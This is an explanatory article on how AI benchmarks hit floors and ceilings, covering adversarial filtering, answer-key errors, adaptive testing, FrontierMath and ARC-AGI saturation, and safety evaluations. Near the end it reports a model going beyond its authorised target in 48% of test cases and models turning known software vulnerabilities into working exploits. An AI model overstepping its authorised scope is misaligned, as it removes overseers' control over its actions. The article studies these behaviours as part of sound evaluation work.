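Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models and four datasets. Their filter, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items. It removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process. The researchers filtered each dataset with each model in turn and tested all 18 models on the filtered datasets.

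Every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, except the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose. Random reshuffling would have moved some models up, so this is good evidence that a model is penalized when it is used as the filter.

The filter also created a floor. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, all scores on MNLI and a similar dataset fell between about 35% and 45%, where chance level is 33%. The order of the models changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues point out that a few lucky answers can change a model's rank when scores are this close together.

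*Humanity's Last Exam* gives much weaker evidence that filtering penalises the models used in the filter. The four models outside it did better on average, but three were newer reasoning models that would probably have scored higher anyway. The fourth, the older Grok 2, scored below three of the four models in the filter. A filter that tries each question once on several models should penalise any one of them less than AFLite does.

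Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the models used to filter it. They also suggest filtering with a varied group of models, though this would cost more and still favour items with disputed labels.

### Faulty answers that survive the filter

A filter that removes questions a model answers correctly keeps nearly every question with a wrong answer key, because the model's correct answer is marked wrong. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the filter for *Humanity's Last Exam*. If each attempt was a separate question and 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys, about 2,100 of the questions that passed, or 16%, would have wrong keys. Phang and colleagues found a related effect, in which stronger filter models left a higher proportion of items that human labellers had disagreed on.

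Human review can remove such items, but the reviewers of *Humanity's Last Exam* did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Several audits followed:

- Phan and colleagues had experts examine two samples of 200 questions, with a chance for the authors to reply. They estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set.
- The organisation FutureHouse examined the biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that it found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, judged against published research.
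- Phan and colleagues then reviewed a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions and found 18% disagreement. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so much of the dispute with FutureHouse is about how many experts must agree.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

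The flaws that Zhai and colleagues list range from formatting errors to wrong answers, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on their version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Part of this gain may come from the procedure, because the experts who made the final decisions consulted repeated attempts by leading models, which could favour questions that models can solve.

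If every disagreement in the 15.4% estimate is an error in the answer key, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 85%. These errors mattered little for the ranking at launch, when no model scored above 14%, but they matter more as scores rise. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that all scores were still below 30% in mid-2025. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, November 2026) gives the best score without tools as 46.9%, for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had released several stronger models by then, so the best current score is probably higher.

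A score of 46.9% is in the middle of the scale, where a benchmark can separate models well. The severe filter kept *Humanity's Last Exam* useful for a long time, but it also caused a floor effect at launch and many doubtful answers.

### A milder filter

Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule in *WorldBench*, a set of 2,000 four-option questions about images. They listed 2,000 visual concepts, from crabs to shopping-cart pages, and found an image for each. Annotators then revised each question until at least one of three or four leading models got it wrong, even if the others got it right.

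The rule for filtering out easy items strongly affects a benchmark's difficulty. Suppose four filter models each solve 80% of a pool, each model solves the same items on every run, and the models' failures are unrelated. Keeping the items that at least one model fails leaves 59% of the pool, and each filter model scores 66% on it. Keeping only the items that all four fail leaves 0.16% of the pool, and every filter model scores zero. The milder rule still puts the filter models at a disadvantage, since a fifth model that also solves 80% of the pool, with failures unrelated to theirs, would still score 80% on the remaining items.

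The 15 models tested on WorldBench scored from 34.6% to 64.0%. The lowest score is nearly 10 points, or about ten standard errors, above the chance level of 25%, and the next lowest is 41.2%. Yin and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they describe some of the models as only marginally above chance. Corrected for chance, the scores range from 13% to 52%, so the benchmark spreads the models widely and leaves room for higher scores.

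The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was a filter model for only 542 of the questions. Annotators had tested the other questions against earlier models, including older versions of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is therefore only weak evidence that a mild filter is harmless.

The method takes a lot of human work. Annotators need several attempts at many questions, and the team repeatedly reviewed every question for ambiguity. It also had volunteers audit 100 questions and used their findings to guide an AI-assisted check of the whole set. The filter also goes out of date during construction, so some questions were tested against much stronger models than others.

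### Generated tasks with adjustable difficulty

A program can generate items at several levels of difficulty without using any model as a filter. *MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for optimisation problems, such as choosing where to place facilities or in what order to run jobs on machines. Each of its 26 problem types has ten easy, ten medium and ten hard items, for a total of 780.

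To make an item, the program generates a problem and an exact solver finds the best possible answer. Software then turns the same data into a written description and pictures such as maps, networks or timetables. The model being tested has to write a mathematical formulation and code that solves the problem. For most items, it succeeds if its code finds the same best value as the solver. The difficulty levels differ mainly in the problem's structure rather than the size of its numbers.

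Six general-purpose models averaged 43.4% on the easy items and 15.9% on the hard ones. The best two scored 52.1% and 51.3% overall, near the middle of the scale, where scores are most informative. As models improve, their scores on the easy items will approach the ceiling and the hard items will become more informative.

The levels did not separate all the models. Three models specialised in mathematics solved none of the 780 items, which puts their true success rate below about 0.4% if the items are independent. A still easier level might separate them, or their failures might have another cause. Li and colleagues help to distinguish these explanations by reporting how often a model's code runs at all and by repeating the test with the data supplied as text, which removes the need to read the pictures.

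Most of the work is in building a generator, a solver and a drawing program for each type of problem. After that, new items take little work to add, and the solver guarantees that each has a correct answer. The approach only works for tasks whose answers a computer can verify. Also, because Li and colleagues have published their code, a developer could generate thousands of similar problems for training, which would raise scores without necessarily improving performance on other tasks.

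A builder should still test the levels on real models, because Pall's difficulty labels did not match the actual order of difficulty for most models.

### Stricter scoring of easy items

Easy items can also separate strong models if the scoring rule rewards only consistently correct answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answer 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but they score between 80.5% and 92.4% when they must get all four variants in a family right.

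The range grows from 2 points to 12, but separation improves by a smaller factor. There are only 136 families, and if each counts as one item tested once, the 12-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors, compared with about 1.9 for the 2-point gap. The stricter rule also changes what the benchmark measures, from whether a model can do a task to whether it does so reliably. It lowers weak models' scores the most. The lowest family score among the 12 models in the paper's main comparison was 18.6%, so the same rule would soon produce a floor on harder items.

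### Pilot tests

A pilot test shows where items lie before the benchmark is fixed. The builder runs every draft item several times on a weak, a middling and a strong model, and sorts the items by the results:

- If the strong model succeeds and the weak one fails, the item separates current models and belongs in the main set.
- If all three succeed, the builder keeps a few such items so that smaller models do not all score zero.
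- If all three fail, someone checks the answer key, and a limited number of sound items can then serve as a reserve for future models, as in DatBench.
- If the weak model succeeds and the strong one fails, the item may have a wrong key or may test an unrelated skill.

A few runs per item measure its difficulty only roughly. A model with a 10% chance of solving an item will fail it five times in a row 59% of the time, so the items never solved in five runs include many that are within reach. The pilot models should also be left out of the published ranking. Selecting items based on their results exaggerates the gaps between them, for the same reason that filtering out items a model solves lowers that model's score.

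The cost of running draft tasks to gauge their difficulty depends almost entirely on the kind of task. Short questions are cheap to run thousands of times, but running 100 draft office tasks like those in AA-Briefcase five times each would cost over $15,000 with a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5.

### Proof that people can solve the items

A very hard item is useful only if it has a correct answer that someone can reach. ARC-AGI-3 uses human testers to show that its items can be solved, and ExpertCrowd-SWE uses reference solutions. For academic questions, an expert can show this by solving the item without seeing the official answer.

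Suppose 15% of the items that pass a filter are faulty. An independent expert reaches the official answer on 70% of the sound items and, by coincidence or by making the same mistake, on 2% of the faulty ones. Keeping only the items where the expert's answer matches the official one reduces the faulty share from 15% to about 0.5%. But the builder loses 30% of the sound items, probably including the hardest. A second expert, or a discussion with the item's author, can recover some of them.

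If a full solution takes two hours, this check requires 5,000 hours of expert time for 2,500 questions, compared with about 200 hours at five minutes per question. Some questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* draw on contributors' own experiments, which outside experts may be unable to verify from published work, however long they spend. Expert effort may still be worthwhile, since *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age.

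### Choosing items for each model

An adaptive test matches its items to each model's ability. After every answer, software updates its estimate of that ability and selects the unused item that provides the most information at that level. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same procedure for safety tests.

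With the spread of difficulties in the earlier table, a fixed test of 100 items provides total information of about 15 for a model at the centre. An adaptive test could match that with 60 items, if enough items near the model's level were available. For a model three units from the centre, it could match the fixed test's information with 33 items. The savings are greater when items differ in discrimination, because an adaptive test also favours the most discriminating items.

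*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested this on six language models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. The researchers first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 other models. With 50 items per benchmark, they obtained these averages, where lower is better:

| Method | Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | Fluctuation between saved versions |
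|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Replacing percentages with ability estimates accounts for most of the improvement in predicting ranks, and adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation. The improvement in predicting ranks shrinks as tests get longer. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 for the ordinary method and 8.3 for the adaptive one.

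The adaptive test also avoided faulty items, which tend to have low discrimination. Its 100-item sets from MMLU contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled items, compared with 0.75 in random sets. The test can also stop once an estimate is precise enough, which for one model on HellaSwag took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Adaptive selection cannot remove a floor if the benchmark has no easy items. When the easiest item is four units above a model's ability, its information is only 0.018. At the top, items that none of the 102 models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the procedure has no sound basis for selecting among them for a stronger model. The researchers therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

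The other drawbacks are practical. A new benchmark has no results to estimate difficulty from, so its builder must first run many models on the full set. Models then answer different items, which rules out simple item-by-item comparisons such as McNemar's test. Readers also have to trust an ability estimate that they can't check by counting correct answers.

### Scores without an upper limit

Some benchmarks report a number that has no fixed maximum. An Elo rating, like the one on AA-Briefcase, follows this formula:

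chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The Elo formula is the item response curve on a different scale, with an opponent in place of an item. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives ratings for a test of 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 is 67 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 60% of their comparisons. Their 95% intervals, 1,246 to 1,297 and 1,176 to 1,232, do not overlap.

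When models are compared head to head, their opponents improve along with the field, so the results stay close enough to be informative without anyone having to write harder tasks. But the ratings are only relative, as on AA-Briefcase, and the method needs many comparisons and a judge who can see the differences. If every model's work looks perfect to the judge, the results become random and the ratings bunch together, producing a ceiling effect even though the scale has no maximum.

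Another approach combines many benchmarks on one open-ended scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. New benchmarks can extend such a scale as models approach the maximum scores on old ones. But each benchmark still has a ceiling, so if a model scored 100% on all of them, the data would give only a lower limit on its ability.

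A combined index can hide large differences too. Lee reports that Astra leads with 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on the software version. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees.

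## Tracking models as a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy

Suppose a developer releases six models, each two units more able than the last on the scale of the item response curve. The developer tests them on a benchmark whose items all have the same difficulty, halfway between the abilities of the third and fourth models. The six models then score about 1%, 5%, 27%, 73%, 95% and 99%. Ability rises by the same amount with each release, but the scores change little at first, jump in the middle and change little again at the end.

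| Model | Score, single difficulty | Rise in points | Score, spread of difficulties | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | | 2% | |
| 2 | 5% | 4 | 12% | 9 |
| 3 | 27% | 22 | 35% | 24 |
| 4 | 73% | 46 | 65% | 30 |
| 5 | 95% | 22 | 88% | 24 |
| 6 | 99% | 4 | 98% | 9 |

The last two columns are for a benchmark whose items are spread evenly from three units below the middle difficulty to three units above it. Its scores rise more evenly, but the first and last steps still look small.

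An analyst can undo much of this distortion by plotting the log-odds of each score, ln(score / (1 − score)). The log-odds rise by exactly 2 at every step when all items are equally difficult, and by 1.2 to 1.8 with the spread of difficulties. However, the conversion also magnifies chance differences near the ends of the scale. On a 100-item benchmark, a second correct answer raises a model's score from 1% to 2%, which adds about as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50% to 67%.

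### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Software checks the answers, which are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing almost never works. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), leading models solved less than 2% of the original three tiers in November 2024. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best model scored about 5%.

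| Model | Date | Score | Version of Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Revised |

The three middle scores on the original version come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The others come from 量子位.

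The log-odds rose by 2.4 units in the eight months to March 2026, and by another 2.7 units in the next three. Part of that acceleration may come from the revision of FrontierMath. OpenAI had found more errors in the benchmark than expected, and Epoch AI used two language models to look for suspect problems before mathematicians reviewed them. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 Tier 4 problems were corrected and 7 removed in June, which left 43. Two of those are public, so scores now refer to the other 41.

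The 19 faulty problems made up 38% of the original 50. If models could earn no credit on them, the highest possible score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already earned about three fifths of the available marks. The rise to Claude Fable 5 would be 1.8 units instead of 2.7. The faulty problems probably had a smaller effect than this, because a model can sometimes work out the intended question. Running one model on both versions would measure the effect directly.

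Astra's 97.6% equals 40 of 41 problems. It also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was close to his own. The test can no longer rank the leading models. Claude Fable 5's 90.2% equals 37 problems. Even if Astra solved all of those and three more, two equally capable models that differed on three problems would have a one-in-four chance of all three being solved by the same model.

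### The ARC-AGI-2 competition

ARC-AGI-2 is the set of grid puzzles that preceded the games of ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's annual competition, entrants' programs run offline on hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists a winning score of 24.03% and a fifth-place score of 6.53%. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the following year with 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold ARC Prize had set for its Grand Prize.

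The winning score rose by 67 points, or 3.5 units of log-odds. Most of that range lies in the steep part of the curve relating log-odds to score. The same gain in log-odds would raise a score of 1% only to 25%, and a score of 91.25% only to 99.7%.

The 2025 winner's score also understated what AI could do at the time, so a forecast based only on the competition would have started too low. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and that a system the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize tests commercial models on separate hidden puzzles, but it suggests that part of the later rise came from small offline systems catching up with expensive ones.

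### What the early scores could have predicted

Experts who assessed FrontierMath while scores were at the floor expected slower progress than occurred. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest of the original three tiers. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, but AI solved the last of them after 14 months.

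Extrapolating the first two scores would have given a better central estimate. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 13% in October, an increase of 1.0 in log-odds. At that rate, it would have reached 85% by September 2026. But those two scores represent about two and six solved problems. Treating them as independent samples of 48 problems gives a 95% interval for September 2026 of about 1% to over 99.9%. An analyst in October 2025 could not have ruled out either saturation or another year at the floor.

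Repeated runs contain more information than a single score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
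| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs brought a smaller gain, so Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems GPT-5 could solve would level off below 50%. To check this, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none. Across all available runs of all models, 165 problems (57%) were solved at least once. Allowing for further runs, Epoch AI estimated that the models available at the time could solve at most 70%.

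Epoch AI had separately projected that a single model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. The repeated runs made this more believable, because models would get most of the way to 70% by reliably solving problems that some model had already solved.

The estimate allowed for faults in up to 10% of the problems, but the 2026 revision later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 43%. That left 57% unchanged, the same share that models had solved by October 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since some of the solved problems may have been among the faulty ones. But errors in the answer key probably explain part of the models' apparent limit.

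### A successor that starts at the floor

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a much harder test. It contains 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that had no known solution as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the other four models settled none.

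These scores alone do not show that Astra is better. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 0.8% to 10%, and a model that solved none of the 68 items could have a true rate as high as about 4.4%. But in repeated attempts, Astra settled one of its two conjectures six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so those successes were not luck. It settled three more conjectures, though each solution cost over $300. All 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. All of these attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

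Requiring proofs in Lean may account for part of the floor. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026, and the ordinary written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. A model that finds a correct argument may therefore run out of money before expressing it in Lean.

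First Proof (2026) avoids that obstacle by having experts grade ordinary written proofs. Its ten problems from October 2026 had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven, and a harness built around Astra solved nine. Astra therefore scores well above the floor on this test of research mathematics and near the floor on the other. The two tests differ in both difficulty and format.

### Joining several benchmarks on one scale

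The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the model behind it, in which each AI model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed average scores. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and the published scale puts GPT-5 at 150.

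No model has to take every benchmark, but the benchmarks need models in common. Suppose both slopes are 1 and one model scores 73% on an old benchmark and 5% on a new one. Its capability is one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and three below the new one's, so the new benchmark is four units harder. If a second model that never took the old benchmark scores 27% on the new one, its capability is three units above the old one's difficulty, and it would score about 95% there.

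In practice, the slope of a new benchmark is unknown too. Estimating it requires at least two models of different known capability, with scores well away from 0% and 100%. Scores near those limits give imprecise estimates. For example, Astra solved 40 of 41 problems on Tier 4 and 2 of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős. With both slopes fixed at 1, FrontierMath Erdős is an estimated 7.2 units harder, but the 95% interval runs from about 4.8 to 9.6. The four models that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős add only a lower limit on this difference. A third benchmark of intermediate difficulty would link the two much better.

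The fit can give only a lower limit for a model at the ceiling of every test, and only an upper limit for one at the floor of every test. The intervals that Epoch AI published for the index in mid-2026 fit this pattern at the top:

| Model | Index | Distance to lower limit | Distance to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
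| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 2.9 | 9.0 |

The distance from a model's score to the upper limit of its interval more than doubles from the weakest model to the strongest, while the distance to the lower limit hardly changes. Ceilings are a likely cause but not the only one, because even GPT-4o's interval is lopsided. Claude Fable 5, at 161.0, is 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap far too small for the index to resolve.

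The fit also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. If most of the models scored on both a new mathematics test and the older tests are unusually good at mathematics, the fit will make the new test look easier than it is for other models.

### When a suite runs out of long tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This scale has no upper limit, and people without technical knowledge can understand it.

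The estimate is reliable only if the suite contains tasks both shorter and longer than the model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model completes eight of a suite's ten longest tasks, each of which takes people 16 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The curve then crosses 50% at about 79 hours, five times the length of the longest tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for eight successes in ten is 49% to 94%, which corresponds to horizons from about 15 hours to about 410 hours.

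Two or three changed results could therefore move the estimate by weeks of working time. The calculation also assumes that the slope is known and stays the same beyond 16 hours. METR had this problem in February 2026, when it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. It warned that the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks.

Longer tasks would fix the problem, but someone has to time people on them. If three people each attempt ten 64-hour tasks, the timing takes 1,920 hours of skilled work. Until such tasks exist, an evaluator can report that a horizon is above a certain length instead of a single figure. Reporting the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time also helps, because that length is more likely to fall within the suite's range.

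### Zeros and perfect scores in safety tests

In a test for a dangerous ability, a floor effect may lead a developer to release a model with too few protections.

The mathematical conjectures show how this could happen. Astra settled five of them, but three of the solutions cost more than the $300 limit. A safety test with the same limit would have recorded those three abilities as absent, although a well-funded attacker could have used them. A score of zero can also be misleading if it results from refusals that an attacker knows how to get around. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should therefore switch off its safeguards where possible and report how scores change with the budget.

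A score of zero on a test of behaviour also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Sol's result shows that the test can detect the behaviour, but Astra's zero is still an estimate. If it came from 100 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

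When every model scores zero on a dangerous task, no result like Sol's confirms that the test works. An evaluator can add a positive control, such as an easier version of the task or a run with the crucial step supplied. If the model also fails the control, the zero may come from the setup.

Once a model reaches a perfect score, a benchmark cannot measure further increases in risk. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI ran it without production safeguards, and the score rose from 78.5% for Sol to 100% for Astra. On a related test, ExploitGym, Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%, so that test could still measure improvement.

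OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have learned about the historical vulnerabilities during training, so it built a new version of ExploitBench using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39% on the new version.

The 61-point drop has at least two possible explanations. Astra may have partly remembered the older vulnerabilities, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. Running Sol on both versions would help distinguish these explanations, especially if Sol's training ended before some of the older vulnerabilities became public. In either case, the rebuilt test is better for measuring the next model because it leaves room for higher scores. A score of 39% does not show that Astra is harmless, since an attacker needs only one working exploit.

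### What to publish beside a score

The history of FrontierMath shows how much a bare percentage can leave out. A reader needs at least the following:

- The number of items solved and attempted, with an interval. "40 of 41" makes it clear that one problem is worth 2.4 points.
- The lowest and highest meaningful scores, meaning chance level and an estimate of how many items have faulty answers.
- The number of missing answers. On the original Tier 4, Grok 4 scored 2%, but technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Had it solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.
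- The limits on each attempt. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running into the old limit.
- The versions of the items, the scoring rule and the harness, so that readers do not mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.
- Results for each item. If the items must stay secret, the builder can publish the marks under code numbers.
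- The names of any developers with access to the items, and separate scores on items they have not seen.

The last point matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.07 for the difference. Leaked answers would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

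### When to extend, repair or retire a benchmark

A builder should repair a benchmark as soon as an audit finds faults, and update the old scores at the same time. Epoch AI made two corrections to Tier 4 in January 2026 that required different kinds of update. One fixed a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. The other fixed a faulty problem statement, so models had to attempt the problem again. Epoch AI saved money by rerunning only models that had scored over 10%, but one problem was worth 2.1 points, a large share of a score below 10%.

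Extending a benchmark means adding items at the end of the scale where scores are bunching. If the best model scores below about 5%, the benchmark needs easier items. An item has lost more than a third of its information once models solve it over 80% of the time, but a builder who waits until then to start on harder items may be too late. The best score on Tier 4 rose from 38% to 90% in about three months, partly because of the revision. Work on harder items should therefore start when the best model reaches about 50%. The old items should stay in use for a time so that some models have informative scores on both sets.

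A benchmark can no longer track the leading models when even a perfect score would not be a significant improvement on the best score so far. As with scores near zero, two models must differ on at least six items for the gap to be significant at the 0.05 level, however long the test is. A benchmark therefore reaches this point when the best model fails five or fewer of the sound items. Tier 4 reached it before Astra appeared, when Claude Fable 5 failed only four items.

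A benchmark that is no longer used to compare the best models can still rank smaller ones and reveal when a new version of a strong model has lost an ability. Evaluators can also drop individual items. To deal with leaked solutions to the Erdős conjectures, Epoch AI plans to leave out any conjecture settled before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

A replacement benchmark usually has to differ in kind as well as in difficulty. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues, in an article summarised in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only items, short tasks, easy grading and the assumption that human experts do better than AI. FrontierMath Erdős keeps easy grading, but its tasks are long and no human expert has solved them. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test the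 invention of new ideas.

First Proof instead replaces its problems with every batch, which prevents leaks but makes progress hard to measure. OpenAI's model solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second, but with ten different problems in each, that gain is only about one standard error. Running a few older models on every new batch would show whether the problems had become easier. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so benchmark builders have to run them while they are still available.
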